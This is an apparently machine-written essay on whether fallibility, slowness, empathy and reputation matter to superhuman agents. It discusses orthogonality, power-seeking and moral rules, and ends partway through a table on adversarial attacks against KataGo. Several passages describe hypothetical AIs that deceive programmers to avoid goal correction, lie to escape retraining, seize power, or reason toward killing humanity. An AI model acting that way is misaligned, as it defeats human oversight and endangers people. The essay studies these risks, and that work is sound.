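# Are human traits such as fallibility, slowness, empathy and reputation useful to superhuman decision makers?

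## What does it mean for a human trait to be useful to a superhuman agent?

Human decision makers get facts wrong, take time to think, feel some of what others feel, learn most of what they know from other people and depend on other people's good opinion. Philosophers, economists and psychologists have all written about whether such traits help or hinder the person who has them. Research on artificial intelligence raises the further question of whether these traits, or the functions they serve, would matter to a system that makes far better choices than any human.

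Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes artificial agents roughly as systems that have goals in the outside world and beliefs about it, and that act in whatever way they believe will best achieve those goals. A goal in this sense is whatever the system's choices aim at, and having one doesn't imply feeling anything. A superhuman agent is such a system that outperforms people, either in a narrow domain or in general. A program that beats every professional at the board game Go is superhuman only at Go. A general superintelligence, which nobody has built yet, would outdo people in nearly every domain, including politics and scientific research. How broad an agent's abilities are affects which human traits can matter to it. A Go program can make mistakes, so fallibility applies to it, but it has no use for a reputation because it has nobody to betray.

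Fallibility is the tendency to make errors of fact, reasoning or value. Humility means acting on a correct estimate of one's own fallibility, which differs from having a modest manner. It requires calibration, the match between how confident an agent is and how often it is right. If a calibrated forecaster gives each of a hundred events a 90 percent chance, about ninety of them happen. Deference means letting another party's judgement decide, even against one's own. Slowness is the time a decision maker takes to settle a question after first meeting it.

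The remaining traits concern other people. Social integration means depending on others for information, cooperation and correction. Reputation is what others believe about an agent's past conduct and use to decide how to treat it. A good reputation brings benefits later, so its value depends on the agent's discount factor, the weight between 0 and 1 that it gives to the next round's payoff relative to this one's. At a discount factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 next round counts as 9 now. Empathy covers two abilities, and people often have one without the other. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another person feels, and affective empathy is sharing the feeling. Compassion is concern for the other person's welfare. It can exist with or without affective empathy, and someone can have cognitive empathy without compassion, as a skilled con artist does.

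### Useful to whom?

A trait can be useful for the agent's own goals or for the people its choices affect. People debating AI often shift between these two standards. Bostrom (2012) makes the underlying point about technology in *The Superintelligent Will*. Mechanised looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who foresaw the end of their trade may have had good reasons to oppose the looms.

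Dependence on others can hinder an agent and still protect the people its decisions affect. A trading system whose only goal is profit for its owner might need a bank's staff to approve each large trade before it can complete it. By the standard of the system's own goal, this dependence is a defect, because the system misses good trades while it waits and would earn more if it approved its own. The dependence is useful to the bank's customers because it gives a person the chance to catch a ruinous order. Both judgments depend on the facts of the case. Approval may raise the system's profits if the staff know of risks that it has no data on, and it does nothing for the customers if the staff approve every trade without reading it.

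The two standards also support different conclusions. If a superintelligence would fail at its own projects without humility, there is reason to expect it to acquire some. The fact that people would be safer around a humble superintelligence is a reason for its designers to build humility in, but not a reason to expect it to develop humility on its own. The standards coincide only to the extent that the agent's goals include the welfare of the people affected.

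A related distinction is between instrumental value, which something has as a means to something else, and final value, which it has for its own sake. An agent might keep its promises because its partners reward reliability, or because keeping promises is one of its ultimate aims. These two motives can look the same to an observer for a long time.

### A trait and the work it does

A trait's function is what it does for its owner, and something other than the trait might do the same thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill humanity, rely a good deal on this distinction between a trait and its function. Their worked example is curiosity, which they discuss in the book's online supplement under the title *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*.

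They start from an argument they partly accept. An agent that never investigated anything would miss facts it needs, so (the argument runs) a superintelligence that lacked curiosity would give itself some. Yudkowsky and Soares agree about the need to investigate. They deny that delight in discovery is the only alternative to ignorance, because an agent can estimate what a piece of information is worth and go and get it when the worth exceeds the cost. Decision theorists call this quantity the value of information. It is the expected result of the best decisions made with the information, minus the expected result of the best decisions made without it. With U for utility, a for the available actions and x for the possible findings:

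V = E_x[max_a E(U | a, x)] − max_a E(U | a)

Suppose a patch of discoloured soil has a one in a thousand chance of hiding something worth 500 units, and an agent who walks past gets nothing. Finding out is then worth half a unit. The agent should look if that means giving up a tenth of a unit, but not if it means giving up a whole one. Information that could not change any decision is worth nothing.

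One might object that curiosity is useful exactly when nobody can do this calculation, as when a person pokes at odd soil for no reason and finds treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that evolution tuned people to find some oddities more interesting than others, and that a different kind of mind could study past lucky discoveries and derive a policy from them, such as always investigating a strange squawking in the bathroom, and investigating discoloured ground when that takes little effort. Such a mind might well do better than people, whose curiosity evolved before science. People long accepted an angry Thor as an explanation of lightning, and students often find the real explanation dull.

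Such an agent would also have no reason to add the emotion later. Yudkowsky and Soares compare adding it to taking a pill that makes a person love opening car doors. People open car doors to get somewhere, and the pill would not help them get there. The chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without any thrill of victory to motivate it.

*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity*, an earlier post by Soares, separates three things that people confuse: behaving as curious humans do, having a drive that produces that behaviour, and valuing curiosity for its own sake. The usefulness of curiosity gives an agent a reason only for the behaviour. One reader's reply compares curiosity to play in kittens. Kittens play because play teaches them to hunt, and each generation has to learn afresh because cats can't pass on their trained brains. A robot cat would not have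 this constraint, since it could receive a copy of a trained network on its first day, and so it would gain nothing from play.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the same argument about boredom, friendship and humour, and, in *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, about honour. They also say people wrongly expect intelligence to bring empathy and a fairness based on fear of a bad reputation. They consider the passionless calculation the most likely outcome, but accept that language models may come to value some useful habits for their own sake, as humans did.

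The argument assumes that some other method performs the same function using fewer resources. Yudkowsky and Soares defend this by arguing that any agent with finite resources gets more of what it aims at by using them efficiently. That gives agents a general reason to prefer efficient methods, but it does not settle which method is more efficient for a particular trait, once we count the resources spent on finding the substitute, running it and dealing with its mistakes. Bostrom notes a case where a flaw may be worth keeping. An agent with inconsistent probabilities can lose money to a clever bookmaker, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker may save more effort by leaving the inconsistency alone.

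There are two objections to this assumption. One, from another reply to Soares's post, is about how a system would become superintelligent in the first place, even if a finished superintelligence could explore as part of a plan. A curiosity drive gives a learning system extra reward for discovering things, which helps it improve through free play. If that is right, the drive may be the most efficient method during training even if it is a poor one later.

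The other objection comes from Heylighen (2026), who argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that values built in from the start are what make choice possible. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry without working out the odds of poisoning. Heylighen follows the psychologist Donald Campbell in calling such reactions vicarious selectors, because they stand in for natural selection and remove bad options before they can kill. An agent without them, working everything out from a single goal such as making paperclips, would have to list every possible obstacle (termites, rust, sunspots), then every remedy, then every way the remedies interfere with one another. For example, replacing wooden beams with metal ones keeps out termites but introduces rust. Heylighen holds that no physically possible computer could complete this task.

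This is a good argument against an agent that calculates everything, but Yudkowsky and Soares's case doesn't depend on such an agent. A rule like "always investigate squawking, and investigate odd soil when doing so takes little effort" is also a shortcut, and an agent could have learned thousands like it. Heylighen shows that a capable agent needs some built-in sense of what is relevant. It would take a further argument to show that this sense must resemble the human one, with empathy and other human traits.

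### What intelligence leaves open

Heylighen argues against what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom allows small exceptions, since a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid may not remain intelligent for long.

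Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so an agent can be intelligent in this sense without being fully rational. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain in the ordinary way except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Similarly, there may be moral truths that would move any fully rational being, and an agent could plan superbly without the ability to grasp them.

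In *Orthogonality*, Yudkowsky and Soares give a more mechanical defence of the thesis. Someone who must sell tiny titanium cubes to feed a family could become very good at working out how to make them. Another mind could run the same calculations with the results wired straight to its actions, so that it makes cubes and has no other aim. It might get full marks in an ethics exam because it can compute which act is kindest, but the answer would not affect what it does next.

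The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* points out that these include nice AIs as well as paperclip makers. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* objects that writers defend this modest claim and then assume a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation will be almost unrelated in practice. Heylighen's argument bears on the stronger claim. Language models learn from human writing, which mixes knowledge and values, so Heylighen expects them to absorb both. This could be true of language models even if paperclip makers are possible. Learning from human writing also doesn't guarantee that a model will end up with the values in it, because developers then train many of these models by rewarding success at tasks, and the reward may not favour those values.

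Bostrom lists humility, selflessness and benevolent concern for others among the values we cannot assume a superintelligence will have. Its high capability is not evidence that it has or lacks them.

The companion thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that some means help with so many different ends that agents with very different final goals will tend to seek them. Bostrom's examples include staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, and gaining better reasoning, better technology and more resources. For instance, a system whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate more of them if nobody switches it off. Anyone who hopes that a superhuman agent will find cooperation or caution useful, whatever its goals, is making the same kind of claim about the functions of those traits.

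Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are often made together: that something would help with many goals, that many agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of catastrophe for humanity. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even with no risk of capture, because fairness and other people's welfare also matter. Likewise, proving that the work of empathy would help a superhuman agent does not prove that the agent will find a way to do it. Thorstad also reports asking the language model GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours for research if its sole aim were to cure cancer fast. The model said no and gave moral reasons. This is rather weak evidence of how it would act, because the cube maker could have written the same answer.

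Tarsney tests how much of the thesis holds when it is stated precisely. He takes an agent that maximises expected utility, draws its utility function at random to represent complete ignorance of its goals, and asks which options it is more likely to choose. Under several definitions of power as a wide range of reachable outcomes, the agent tends to choose the option that gives it more power. But no definition that passes this test can rank every pair of options, because which option gives more power can depend on the agent's goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely. Another lets it raise one outcome's probability to 3/12, leaving the others at 1/12 each. An agent that finds nine outcomes perfect and one worthless prefers the first option, which has an expected utility of 1 against 11/12. An agent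 that values only one outcome prefers the second, which has an expected utility of 1/4 against 1/9.

Tarsney concludes that the thesis predicts most about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. It predicts much less in a world of many rivals, where trying to seize power is risky and rules out other good options. The usefulness of reputation and social integration will depend just as much on whether a superhuman agent still has to take others into account.

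### The mosquito decision

All five traits bear on the case of gene drives, which are genetic changes that pass to offspring more often than ordinary inheritance allows and so spread through a population. In Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos* (2026), Fredros Okumu urges countries to test the technology themselves, and cites World Health Organization estimates of 282 million malaria cases and 610,000 deaths in 2024, with 95 percent of the burden in Africa. Rosen, in *Mosquitoes are a choice* (2026), argues that the means to eradicate mosquito-borne disease already exist and that people lack only the courage to use them. *SciDev.Net*'s explainer *Malaria control* (2026) asks who will control the risks and the rules as the research nears Africa.

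Suppose a general superhuman system must decide whether to release a gene drive that would wipe out the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and that nobody could recall. Both features are assumptions made for this example. Some drives aim instead to make mosquitoes block the parasite, and a real design might allow more control.

If the system is fallible, how sure must it be that it has missed no ecological effect and has not misjudged the value of a species before it does something irreversible? Should it defer if a health ministry with a worse record of prediction than the system says no? If the system is slow to act, malaria will go on killing about 1,670 people a day, at the 2024 rate. What could it learn in a year of waiting that would justify those deaths?

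It is unclear whether empathy with parents who lose a child to malaria would improve the system's decision or bias it, and whether the system would give as much weight to the fear of people who never agreed to the release. The value of social integration depends on what villagers, entomologists and regulators know that the system does not, and on whether it should need their consent even if it already knows everything they do. Reputation could matter if the system still needs governments to cooperate, since a release over public objection might make them less willing to do so in the next epidemic.

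## Are moral rules and virtues only for beings with human limits?

If moral rules and virtues exist to make up for human weaknesses, a being without those weaknesses would have no use for them. Aristotle gives an early version of this view in the *Nicomachean Ethics*, where he holds that a god has no virtue, just as an animal has none, because divine goodness is something higher. In book X, he asks what virtuous acts a perfectly happy being could perform. Just people keep contracts and return what others have left in their care, and it would be ridiculous to picture gods doing either. Brave people stand firm in danger, but nothing endangers a god. Generous people need money and somebody to give it to. Praising gods for self-control would insult them, since it would imply that they could have bad desires. Aristotle concludes that the gods spend their time in contemplation.

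Intelligence plays no part in this argument. Each virtue belongs to certain circumstances, and Aristotle's gods are never in them. The same test gives mixed results for a superhuman agent. A system that buys medicines for a hospital makes contracts and looks after other people's money, so it has occasions for justice however clever it is. It may have no occasion for self-control if nothing in it pulls against its plans. Aristotle treats people in the same way: a philosopher can contemplate alone, but needs the moral virtues as far as he lives among others. (David Hume thought that justice would also lose its point between parties of very unequal power.)

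Immanuel Kant, in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), makes a narrower claim about commands. An imperative tells someone what they ought to do, which makes sense only if they might do otherwise. People have inclinations that conflict with the moral law, so they experience the law as an order. A holy will, such as God's, already wants exactly what the law requires, so no imperative applies to it, though the law still describes what it does. A superhuman agent with a holy will would keep its promises without any sense of obligation, so Kant's argument doesn't support the idea that a sufficiently advanced agent may break them.

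The British philosopher R. M. Hare went further and argued that a perfect thinker would not need general principles. *Moral Conflicts* (1978), a lecture whose ideas he developed in the book *Moral Thinking* (1981), divides moral thinking into two levels. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as "don't lie", that they learned growing up and feel guilty about breaking. At the critical level, they work out what to do in one fully described case by looking for a prescription they could accept no matter which of the people involved they were. Hare argues that critical thinking leads to the same judgements as act utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

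Hare imagines two characters who each think at only one of the levels. The archangel has superhuman knowledge and powers of thought, and no human weaknesses. In a new situation, it sees every feature at once, including the consequences of each option, and forms a prescription for that exact case. The prole, named after the workers in George Orwell's *1984*, cannot think critically even with time to spare, and has to take principles from other people. Everyone is a mixture of the two. The more people resemble the archangel, the more they should trust themselves to reason like it, but Hare warns that those who overrate themselves may become fallen archangels.

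Hare gives several reasons why humans need principles. People can learn only fairly simple ones. They also need dispositions that carry over from old situations to new ones, and Hare asks his audience to imagine driving a car while constantly deciding from scratch what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. In an emergency there is no time for critical thinking. Finally, people "cook" their reasoning to suit themselves. Someone in trouble can easily believe that a lie would do a great deal of good and little harm to anyone else.

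Because people cook their moral reasoning to suit themselves, Hare wants moral principles to have emotional force. A navigator can drop a rule of thumb without a qualm, but a moral rule held that lightly would not restrain anyone who was tempted. Hare is glad that a lie detector would catch him out even when he was sure that he ought to lie. He also thinks people should choose principles by their results in ordinary life. If seat belts reduce the risk of injury in 95 percent of severe collisions and increase it in 5 percent, it is rational to always wear one, even though a novelist could describe a crash in which the belt kills the driver.

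The best rule for a perfect agent to apply may therefore be a bad one for people to adopt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* gives the example of adultery. A principle that allowed it when a marriage was already breaking up might do more good than a flat ban if everyone applied it correctly, but less good among people who easily convince themselves that any marriage they want to interfere with is breaking up.

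No real system will fully be an archangel, which knows everything relevant and needs no time to think. As Heylighen's paperclip example suggests, a physical system that tried to work out every case from scratch would never finish. A superhuman agent will therefore need general policies, although it could learn far more complicated ones than a person can. Hare's point about cooking, by contrast, depends on whether the agent's reasoning is biased in its own favour.

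### Corrupted hardware

In *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that human reasoning has this bias because of evolution, and that a well-made AI would not have it. Revolutionaries believe they are morally better than the corrupt rulers they want to replace, and then power corrupts them as well. Yudkowsky suggests that they don't plan this. Some of their ancestors went through the same cycle and had more descendants as a result, so people inherited both the sincere belief and the later behaviour. More generally, humans may have evolved to think they are acting for the good of others when, once they act, other adaptations lead them to benefit themselves.

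If so, a person's feeling that it would be righteous to seize power is weak evidence that it would be. People cannot correct for this by introspection alone, because a distorted judgement seems to them like a plain fact, but they can learn to recognise the behaviour it leads to and forbid it. Yudkowsky's rule is that nobody should cheat to seize power for the good of the tribe, even when this would benefit the tribe. He avoids the milder wording "even when it seems to" because every would-be ruler will answer that in this case the benefit is real.

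The rule is still justified by its consequences. People who reason that the end justifies the means tend to cause harm, so people who want good results should not reason that way. Minds with a different bias would need a different rule. Yudkowsky imagines minds that overestimate how much their self-serving acts harm others. Without a rule to benefit themselves even when this seems to hurt the tribe, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen.

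According to Yudkowsky, the tendency to become corrupt is a specific adaptation that depends on specific brain circuits, so it would not appear by itself in an AI's code. He argues that AIs that made well-calibrated estimates would not need the rule. He applies this to the thought experiment in which the only way to save five people from a train is to push one person in front of it. A human can reply that nobody with a human brain could be certain enough of those facts to act on them. Yudkowsky finds this reply evasive because life sometimes does force such choices on people, but he accepts that AIs without the bias could be certain enough. He would expect a superintelligence to find a better option, but if there were none, he would not be alarmed to hear it say that sacrificing one person was right.

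He makes an exception for a single AI living among humans. It would have to consider whether people might learn from its example and what would happen as the story spread. People who copied its behaviour would still have the bias it lacks.

The argument is persuasive about the bias it describes, but bias is only one source of error. Suppose that someone has a thousand chances to seize power, and that doing so would benefit everyone on just one of them. A self-serving person recognises that one, but also wrongly sees a benefit on 300 of the other 999. When seizing power seems right to this person, it is right one time in 301. Now take an agent with no bias that makes ordinary mistakes on ten of the 999. When seizing power seems right to this agent, it is right one time in eleven, which is much better but still far too unreliable to act on.

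A calibrated agent would know all this, give the benefit a probability of about 9 percent, and not take power, without needing a rule. The argument therefore depends heavily on the agent being well calibrated about this type of decision in particular. An agent can be well calibrated on average, over millions of forecasts about weather and prices, and still be badly overconfident about rare events. Its calibration on coups or irreversible releases of gene drives is difficult to check, because nobody can let it try a thousand of them. Superhuman systems make errors even in the domains where people have tested them most.

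Another objection is that the humans who build the AI have the bias themselves and might pass it on. In 2008 it was natural to imagine programmers writing an AI's code line by line, and a self-serving bias could hardly get into such code by accident. Language models, however, learn from large amounts of human writing, which includes many sincere justifications of self-serving acts. If Heylighen is right that they absorb human values along with human knowledge, they may absorb these justifications too. Experiments are needed to find out whether a given model has done so, because the claim that corruption is a biological adaptation doesn't settle the question.

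An AI could also try to seize power without any bias in its reasoning. Bostrom argues that power helps with a wide range of goals, so an agent with a slightly wrong goal might correctly calculate that taking control would advance that goal. Better calibration would not change this conclusion.

### Rules for an unfinished AI

Yudkowsky takes up this danger in a follow-up essay, *Ethical Injunctions* (2008). He imagines an AI that improves itself while its programmers are still working on its goals. An error gives it the goal of filling the universe with tiny smiling faces. It realises that the programmers would correct this if they knew, so it decides to deceive them. To the programmers, such a decision would be strong evidence that something had gone wrong with the AI's goals. Yudkowsky therefore proposes a rule that the AI must carry out a controlled shutdown if it ever concludes that deceiving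 its programmers is the right thing to do.

The shutdown has to be automatic. If the faulty AI stopped to consider whether to shut down, its faulty goals would lead it to decide not to. An AI that understood it was incomplete could foresee this, and so would have a reason to keep the rule when it rewrote its own code. Yudkowsky admitted that he did not know the mathematics needed to build such a system, and called it only a dream for now. He intended the rule for immature systems, and thought a finished, friendly superintelligence could work out its own safeguards.

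In the same essay, Yudkowsky gives a reason for injunctions that has nothing to do with human evolution. Some kinds of action usually turn out well but occasionally cause a disaster, for reasons the decision maker had not considered. His main example is self-deception. A comforting false belief may do someone good for years, until they find a lump and pray instead of going to a doctor. If history shows that a kind of act tends to go wrong in this way, a calculation in its favour is suspect even when every step is correct, because the danger comes from something the calculation leaves out.

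Any agent whose model of the world is incomplete has this problem. The system deciding about the malaria mosquitoes might calculate that a gene drive would save half a million lives a year with negligible risk to the ecosystem. Even with no self-serving bias, it could have missed a species that depends on the mosquitoes in a way no biologist has recorded. Yudkowsky restricts his conclusion to humans in the title of the earlier essay, but this reason for rules applies to other agents too.

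One reply is that an agent can add the chance of unknown disasters to its calculation and act on the new result. Yudkowsky answers that reasoning about one's own reasoning can also be corrupt. He has noticed that people who think they are cleverer than their ethics always argue for looser rules rather than stricter ones, even though the modern world is more complicated than the one in which the rules arose. Still, he allows exceptions to injunctions. In the Second World War, Norwegian saboteurs sank a ferry carrying heavy water for the German nuclear programme. A watchman had discovered them and agreed to leave them alone, but they decided not to warn him. Eighteen people died, and Yudkowsky says he cannot criticise the saboteurs' choice.

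Hare's former pupil Bernard Williams objected that nobody can really combine Hare's two levels of moral thinking. Someone who is horrified at the idea of killing an innocent man, he argued, sees the killing itself as horrible and cannot also regard the horror as a mere device for producing good results on average. Hare replied that a general can think about tactics and the aim of victory at the same time. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry accepts this for rules of thumb, which a general can drop as soon as they stop helping, but doubts that it works for principles meant to resist temptation. A superhuman agent that obeyed a rule only because obedience usually produces good results would have a worse version of this problem, because it would be very good at spotting the exceptions. Yudkowsky's automatic shutdown avoids this by not letting the agent reconsider.

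### Rules that other people can check

Moral rules also allow people to rely on one another. In a common objection to utilitarianism, a sheriff could prevent a mass lynching by executing one innocent suspect. An archangel in the sheriff's place would hang the suspect whenever the full calculation favoured it. The townspeople could count on a sheriff who never hangs the innocent, but under the archangel they would know that their safety depended on a calculation they could not follow, made with facts they did not have.

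The archangel would include the town's fear in its calculation, as its defenders can point out, but only where people were likely to find out. If it was sure that nobody would ever know, there would be no fear to count, so the townspeople would have no protection in the cases they could not check. If there is a public rule against executing the innocent, an outsider who discovers such an execution can at least say that the sheriff broke the rule, whereas to criticise the archangel, the outsider would have to repeat its calculation.

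People would also have to know that they were dealing with an archangel. *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) lists four things they would need to be confident about before trusting an AI's moral judgement over their own: that its principles are correct, that training gave it those principles, that it can apply them to actual cases, and that its approximations are good where exact application is impossible. If someone were 90 percent sure of each, and the four were independent, they should be only about 66 percent sure of all four. The AI might know that it needed no rules, but this would not give anyone else a reason to let it act without them.

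Some rules also contain knowledge. According to Baron (2023), in *Richard M. Hare*, Hare thought many everyday principles had developed over time into reasonably good guides, so intellectual humility is a reason to follow them even against one's own judgement. This reason is weaker for an agent that knows the whole historical record and can tell which customs worked. It is also weaker because no human society has had experience with the powers such an agent would have.

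### The value of a limited life

In "Transcending Humanity" (1990), Martha Nussbaum accepts much of what Aristotle says about the gods but draws a different lesson from it. She starts with Odysseus, who turns down the goddess Calypso's offer of immortality so he can go home to his ageing wife. Nussbaum argues that courage, generosity and love as people know them get their meaning from risk, need and death. A being that could not lose anything could not have them, so people who wish to become such beings are wishing away much of what they value. They can still try to be better humans, which she regards as a different ambition.

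Nussbaum's argument gives people a reason to value human virtues for their own sake, but a superhuman agent can agree that courage is admirable in mortals without wanting any itself. The argument is therefore more relevant to what people should want for themselves than to what such an agent would find useful.

Alasdair MacIntyre's *Dependent Rational Animals* (1999) argues that because people depend on others, they need virtues such as honesty about their dependence and generosity towards those who can give nothing in return. People begin life helpless, often end it that way, and may be ill or disabled in between. They learn to reason from parents and teachers, and even as adults they rely on friends and colleagues to point out mistakes they cannot see. MacIntyre complains that moral philosophers usually overlook this and picture a healthy adult who needs nobody. An AI has no childhood, but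 it does depend on others for electricity, hardware and information, and might depend on them to find its errors. To the extent that it does, MacIntyre's reasons for acknowledging dependence apply to it. They would no longer apply if it became self-sufficient, as Aristotle's gods are by definition.

### Practices instead of goals

Peli Grietzer rejects Hare and Yudkowsky's shared assumption that an ideal agent starts with an aim and then looks for the best means to it. In *After Orthogonality* (2026), he argues that rational people don't have final goals, and that rational AIs shouldn't either. In his view, people act well by taking part in practices, a term he adapts from MacIntyre. A practice, such as mathematics, friendship or art, is a network of activities, habits, resources and standards of judgement that sustains and develops itself.

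Grietzer's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". He draws on the mathematician Terence Tao, who observed that good mathematics of one kind, such as an elegant proof, tends to lead to good mathematics of other kinds. A mathematician who cares about the future of the subject therefore serves it mainly by doing good mathematics now, whereas someone who wanted only to maximise the amount of mathematical truth that people believe might try bribery, propaganda or fraud. Grietzer thinks virtues have the same structure, so that caring about honesty means promoting it honestly.

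He also sketches how an AI could make decisions this way. Let h(a) stand for how honest an act a is, and H for the total honesty of the agent's acts after it. The agent chooses the act with the highest value of

U(a) = f(h(a)) + g(E[H | a])

where f and g both have upper limits and the limit on g is lower. Say that f can reach 10 and g can reach 3. An AI has made a mistake, and expects its developers to retrain it, perhaps into something less honest, if they find out. Confessing scores 9 for honesty now and 1 for the future, a total of 10. A lie would protect its honest character for a century, but it scores 0 now and at most 3 for the future, so the AI confesses. A slightly less frank confession that scored 8 now and 3 for the future would win with 11, so the agent does give the future some weight. An AI that simply maximised the number of honest acts over its lifetime would tell the lie,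 and might go on to seize power so that nobody could ever make it less honest.

Grietzer's defence of this design doesn't depend on human biology. Any learning agent changes in response to what succeeds, and so do its parts. He gives the example of a democratic government that sets up a secret police to eliminate enemies of democracy and raises their budget whenever they report finding some. The police may grow into a threat to the democracy they were meant to protect. If every part of an agent has to act democratically, or honestly, success strengthens those habits. An agent that instead pursues a distant goal by whatever means work has to foresee and contain all such side effects.

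Grietzer recognises that this works only if acting well usually leads to more opportunities to act well. If honest agents always lost out to dishonest ones, honesty could not sustain itself. He is also unsure where a practice ends. An AI mathematician is doing mathematics when it writes a proof, and arguably when it opens a programming tool, but it is unclear whether it is still doing mathematics when it takes over the Earth for computing power. A marriage counsellor AI on Mars might look after one couple very well while destroying everyone else to improve its service. Grietzer answers that agents need virtues that apply to everything they do, such as kindness and respect, as well as the standards of each practice.

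A great deal therefore depends on how the agent judges what is kind, which the formula takes as given. Grietzer argues that people can do most for the future of a practice by contributing good work to it, because nobody can predict where it should go. He also concedes that this argument may not deter a nearly godlike agent, like Hare's archangel, that could simulate the whole future of a civilisation. His case for virtue covers many agents far more capable than humans, but it still relies on their foresight being limited.

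### When a rule-follower is dangerous

Many people would feel safer with an AI that followed strict moral rules than with one that calculated consequences. D'Alessandro examines whether deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results, would make an AI safe. He calls an AI morally aligned if a plausible set of moral principles guides it in nearly everything it does, and safe if it is unlikely to cause undue harm, above all human extinction. He argues that an AI can be morally aligned without being safe, and one of his cases starts from a principle that sounds very cautious.

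Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them, so a harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are vastly greater. Having a child creates someone who will feel both pain and pleasure. If causing pain is harming and causing pleasure is benefiting, then having a child is permissible only if the good in the child's life will vastly outweigh the bad. If "vastly" means ten to one and a typical life contains three times as much good as bad, then having children is wrong, even though most lives are well worth living.

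An AI that accepted this conclusion might simply refuse to help anyone have children. Most deontologists think that agents must not do what is morally prohibited but need not stop others from doing it, so the AI would have no duty to prevent human births. D'Alessandro points out that it might still have a duty to avoid its own future wrongs. It could expect people to use it to settle other galaxies or create digital minds, which would bring an immense number of new beings into existence. Some philosophers hold that an agent should commit a smaller wrong now if this is the only way to avoid committing a much greater one later. About 10<sup>10</sup> people are alive today, and D'Alessandro uses estimates of 10<sup>23</sup> or even 10<sup>38</sup> for the beings who might otherwise come to exist. The lower estimate amounts to ten trillion future beings for each living person. The AI might conclude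 that it ought to kill or disable humanity before people could use it in these ways.

An AI with stricter scruples about what it does now might still consider painless mass sterilisation, or try to persuade a small group of powerful people that humanity should die out. It could also switch itself off, but its developers would then probably build a more obedient successor, and the AI might feel responsible for what that successor did. D'Alessandro compares this with someone who learns that brain surgery will turn them into a murderer and would surely feel obliged to prevent the murders.

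The natural remedy is an absolute rule, such as "never kill people". D'Alessandro replies that almost every act carries some tiny risk of killing someone, so an AI that avoided every such risk could do nothing. The rule could instead forbid only acts whose risk is above some threshold, but it would not rank the forbidden acts, and an AI forced to cause either a thousand deaths or human extinction needs to know which is worse.

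The case works only if the AI accepts a disputed principle about harm, counts ordinary births as harmful, is willing to commit a terrible wrong now to avoid its own later ones, and has the power to carry out its plan. D'Alessandro also assumes that developers can give an AI whatever principles they choose. He does not claim that moral training is pointless or that every version of deontology is dangerous. His example shows that a cautious-sounding rule can lead to catastrophe, but not that this is likely.

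Philosophers have argued for years that having children is wrong, and they have not tried to exterminate anyone. D'Alessandro thinks this is because common sense, uncertainty, risk aversion and social pressure stop people from acting on their principles when the results would be disastrous. He suspects that most people who found that their favourite moral theory permitted human extinction would take this as strong evidence against it, but he thinks we cannot count on an AI to do the same. A language model might have picked up some of people's reluctance to act on such theories from human writing, but an AI that was certain of its principles would have no reason to let that reluctance affect its decisions.

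## Do superhuman agents still make serious mistakes?

An AI that is certain of its principles does the most damage when it is wrong, so it matters whether very capable systems still make serious mistakes and whether they can tell when they do. Some of the clearest evidence comes from superhuman Go programs.

### Beating a superhuman Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by surrounding it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) looked for weaknesses in KataGo, a 2019 program that was then the strongest Go program available to the public. They trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it. Go programs usually improve by playing against themselves, but the adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies,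 but it could not see the network's internal workings, and during games it could only place stones or pass, like any player.

The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without looking ahead. Training the adversary took 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The team then barred KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary lost all of its next thousand games.

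A new round of training produced a second adversary with a different strategy. It lures KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. The adversary itself loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before it loses the ring. Looking further ahead helps KataGo, but the adversary still won 72 percent of games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

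People can learn the trick too. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat a top KataGo bot on a public server more than 90 percent of the time without computer help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, which would be enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone.

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small fraction of its practice games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The original adversary soon stopped winning, but Wang and colleagues trained it further and it began to win again. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was more practice on these positions, which newer versions of KataGo had already had. The second was nine rounds of training in which an adversary found an attack and KataGo learned to stop it. The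 third was a Go program built on a different kind of neural network, in case the original kind caused the weakness. New adversaries beat all three. The table gives win rates for variants of the ring attack.

| Version of KataGo | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% | Wang and colleagues |
| 2022, undefended | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
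| May 2023, practised on the attack | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
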